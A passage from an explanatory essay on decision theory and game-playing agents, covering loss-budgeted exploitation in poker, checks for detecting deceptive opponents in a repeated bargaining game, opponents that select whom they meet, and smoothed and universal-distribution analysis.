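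An agent can track its gains and losses in a similar way in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it can guarantee 1 point a round by defecting. Suppose it is willing to give up 1 point in total over 100 rounds, and it cooperates in the first round. If the opponent defects, the agent has reached its limit and defects from then on, so it loses an average of 0.01 points a round. If the opponent cooperates, the agent gets 3 points instead of 1, so it can cooperate in three more rounds where the opponent defects and still stay within its limit. An agent that risks nothing until its opponent has given it more than the guaranteed amount will never learn that an equally cautious opponent would have cooperated too. In a one-shot game, being willing to lose 1 point doesn't help, because that is everything the agent could have guaranteed.

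Damer and Gini propose a method for games that aren't zero-sum. The agent sets one number for its confidence in its prediction of the opponent and another for the risk it will tolerate. The resulting strategy has to do well against the predicted behaviour, hold up against an opponent that plays its own best reply, and limit the loss in the worst case. In a zero-sum game, the last two requirements are the same.

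### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, separate whether a model is right from how much the agent can lose. Their program plays repeated hands of Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. It counts how often the opponent makes each move in each kind of situation, and acts on a frequency only when the evidence shows a clear difference from equilibrium play. It then assumes the smallest difference that fits the evidence and computes restricted responses for several values of *p*.

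Before using any of these strategies, the program calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that strategy, and discards it if the amount exceeds a fixed limit. A mistaken model can therefore reduce what the program wins from a weak opponent, but it can't push the program's expected loss above the limit. The check takes about three milliseconds, while computing the strategy takes nearly seven seconds.

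Li and Huang tested several methods against 24 scripted opponents, playing 800 hands at a time with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. The gains are averages over the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Gain per hand | Most a perfect opponent could win per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted response within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Full best response to the model, half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
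| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The third method gains slightly more than the second but risks almost 14 times as much, because mixing in a full best response also mixes in that response's weaknesses. The first way of leaning towards paper has the same flaw on a smaller scale.

Li and Huang also tried an opponent that first showed an obvious weakness and then, once the program had started exploiting it, switched to the best reply to the program's play. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without the budget.

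To stay safe, the program often waits too long to exploit a real weakness. If an opponent makes a certain move 28% of the time instead of 10%, confirming the difference takes around 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations of each kind of situation. Of 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many situations, the program exploited one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, it won nothing from three opponents that a perfect reply would have beaten by at least 1.3 chips a hand, because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely.

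Evidence is even scarcer in poker, because players who fold don't reveal their cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much of this hidden behaviour an agent can observe while keeping its payoff above a guaranteed minimum. An agent that plays a stranger only once has no observations to use, so Li and Huang's program would play the equilibrium strategy.

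### Noticing that no model fits

An agent can also be wrong about the range of possible opponents. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study an agent whose opponent can simulate it but is too sophisticated for the agent to model. The agent can still notice that its opponent behaves unlike any it knows about.

The main example is a game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver expects one of two kinds of sender. One starts low and raises its offer after a refusal, up to some limit. The other makes random offers. The receiver gains by refusing low offers from the first kind, but refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender offers.

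A sender that can simulate the receiver exploits this by opening with a generous offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then offering very little. A random sender is equally likely to produce any series of offers, so the low ones never count as evidence against the receiver's belief.

Alon and colleagues add two checks. For each kind of sender it knows, the receiver tests whether the pattern of offers is typical of that kind and whether its total reward is close to what that kind would have given it. If no kind passes both, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and refuses every further offer. In a zero-sum game, it would instead switch to the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff.

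The sender can foresee this response, so it makes its offers more varied and more generous to delay detection. In one reported setting, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues use 0.1 a round as the payoff of an exploited receiver. With the best settings, the receiver earned about twice that from the less demanding of two deceptive senders. The other sender wanted to keep at least half of the money. It soon set off the punishment, and except at the most lenient settings, both players ended up with very little.

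False alarms are a serious drawback. When the sender really was random, the receiver wrongly concluded otherwise somewhat less than half the time at the most lenient settings and almost always at the strictest. Even lenient settings reduced the receiver's average reward from 0.5 to about 0.4. The threat to refuse everything is therefore worth making only if enough senders are deceptive and able to foresee it.

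### Opponents that choose whom to meet

The average so far has been over all existing opponents, but the agent's payoff depends on the ones it meets, who may be a very different group. Suppose 20% of a population always defects and the rest match the agent's move. If the agent meets opponents at random, q_C is 0.8 and q_D is 0, so cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting is worth 1.

Now suppose each defector seeks out encounters ten times as often as anyone else. Defectors then make up

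(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8) = 71%

of the opponents that the agent meets. Cooperating is worth 3 × 0.29, or about 0.86, so the agent should defect. Cooperation stops paying when more than two-thirds of the opponents it meets are defectors. The table shows how active defectors must be to reach that point.

| Defectors in the population | Encounters sought by each defector, compared with a matcher |
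|---|---|
| 5% | 38 times as many |
| 10% | 18 times as many |
| 20% | 8 times as many |
| 40% | 3 times as many |

Defectors have a reason to be this active if they can find cooperators, because they get a payoff of 5 from each one they meet. A reputation for cooperating with strangers is enough to attract them, even if nobody searches the agent's code for a weakness. The agent can therefore face an adversary even when nearly everyone in the population is harmless.

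But the agent's reputation depends on its policy, which complicates the comparison. Suppose 80 matchers each meet the agent once and 20 defectors each meet it ten times. The agent earns 240 by cooperating in all 280 encounters. If the defectors would come just as often regardless of its policy, it could earn 280 by defecting. But if they would come only once each when it defects, defecting would earn it only 100.

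In that last case, the agent earns more in total by cooperating, even though most of its opponents take advantage of it. This assumes that it has time for every encounter. If it has time for only 100, defectors take the place of some matchers, and cooperating earns about 86 while defecting still earns 100. So in the same town, trusting customers may be right for a shopkeeper who can serve everyone but wrong for someone who can take on only a few clients.

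The agent can also use the way an encounter began as evidence. An opponent that approached the agent has a 71% chance of being a defector, while one that the agent picked at random has a 20% chance. The agent can therefore cooperate with opponents it picked and defect against those that approached it, though it will wrongly defect against the matchers among them.

### Between the worst case and the average

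In 2010 the defender recommended aiming somewhere between worst-case and average-case analysis, without saying where. Computer scientists already had one precise version of this middle case, smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001 to explain the speed of the simplex algorithm. This algorithm is a standard method for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. It is nearly always fast in practice, although Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that it can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems.

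In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the input, and then random noise slightly changes every number in it. The algorithm's score is its average running time over the noise, for the worst input the adversary could pick. This is worst-case analysis when there is no noise, and close to average-case analysis when there is so much noise that the adversary's choice hardly matters. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex algorithm, the smoothed running time grows only polynomially as the problem gets larger or the noise gets smaller. The bad inputs are so isolated that a little noise usually turns them into easy ones.

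Some weaknesses in a policy are isolated in the same way. Suppose an agent defects against defectors, except that a bug makes it cooperate if the opponent's message contains the number 5,000. A defector that picks a number from 1 to 10,000 at random sets off the bug once in 10,000 games. Omega sets it off every time. A defector that aims for 5,000 but misses by a random amount of up to 50 in either direction sets it off about once in 100 games, which lowers the agent's average score by about 0.01 points a game. The defender was right that a fallible opponent is much less dangerous to this agent than a perfect one.

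An agent that cooperates with every stranger has a different kind of weakness, because any defector can exploit it without being tailored to it. Noise in the opponent's move doesn't justify cooperating, because a defector that sometimes cooperates by mistake does so whichever move the agent makes. But if the agent is uncertain which opponent the adversary manages to send, it should cooperate when the probability that a matcher turns up in the adversary's place is above 1/3.

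In 1992, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved that any algorithm's average running time equals its worst-case running time, up to a constant factor, when inputs are drawn from the universal distribution. This distribution favours inputs with short descriptions by giving each input a weight of roughly 2^(−*k*), where *k* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

This is because the worst input always has a short description: "the input of this length on which this algorithm takes longest". Its weight among inputs of the same length therefore never falls below some fixed amount, however long the inputs are. For the simple version of quicksort, the worst input is a sorted list, which is much easier to describe than a jumbled one.

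An agent might similarly give more weight to simple opponents, and the program that does the most damage to its policy may have a short description too. But the constant factor matters much more in a game. Running time can grow without limit, so the worst case eventually dominates the average even if its weight is tiny. Payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma stay between 0 and 5, so an opponent with a weight of 1/1,000 can change the agent's average by at most 0.005.

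A cooperator's worst opponent, "always defect", is one of the simplest programs. It and "always cooperate" need almost no code, while a program that matches the agent's move has to predict or observe that move first. If each type's weight comes mainly from its simplest program, matchers therefore get no more weight than either unconditional type, so their weight *m* is at most 1/3. The condition for cooperating, 3*m* > 1 + *a* + 4*r*, then can't hold. An agent that judges opponents by simplicity alone should defect until it has evidence that matchers are more common than their simplicity suggests.
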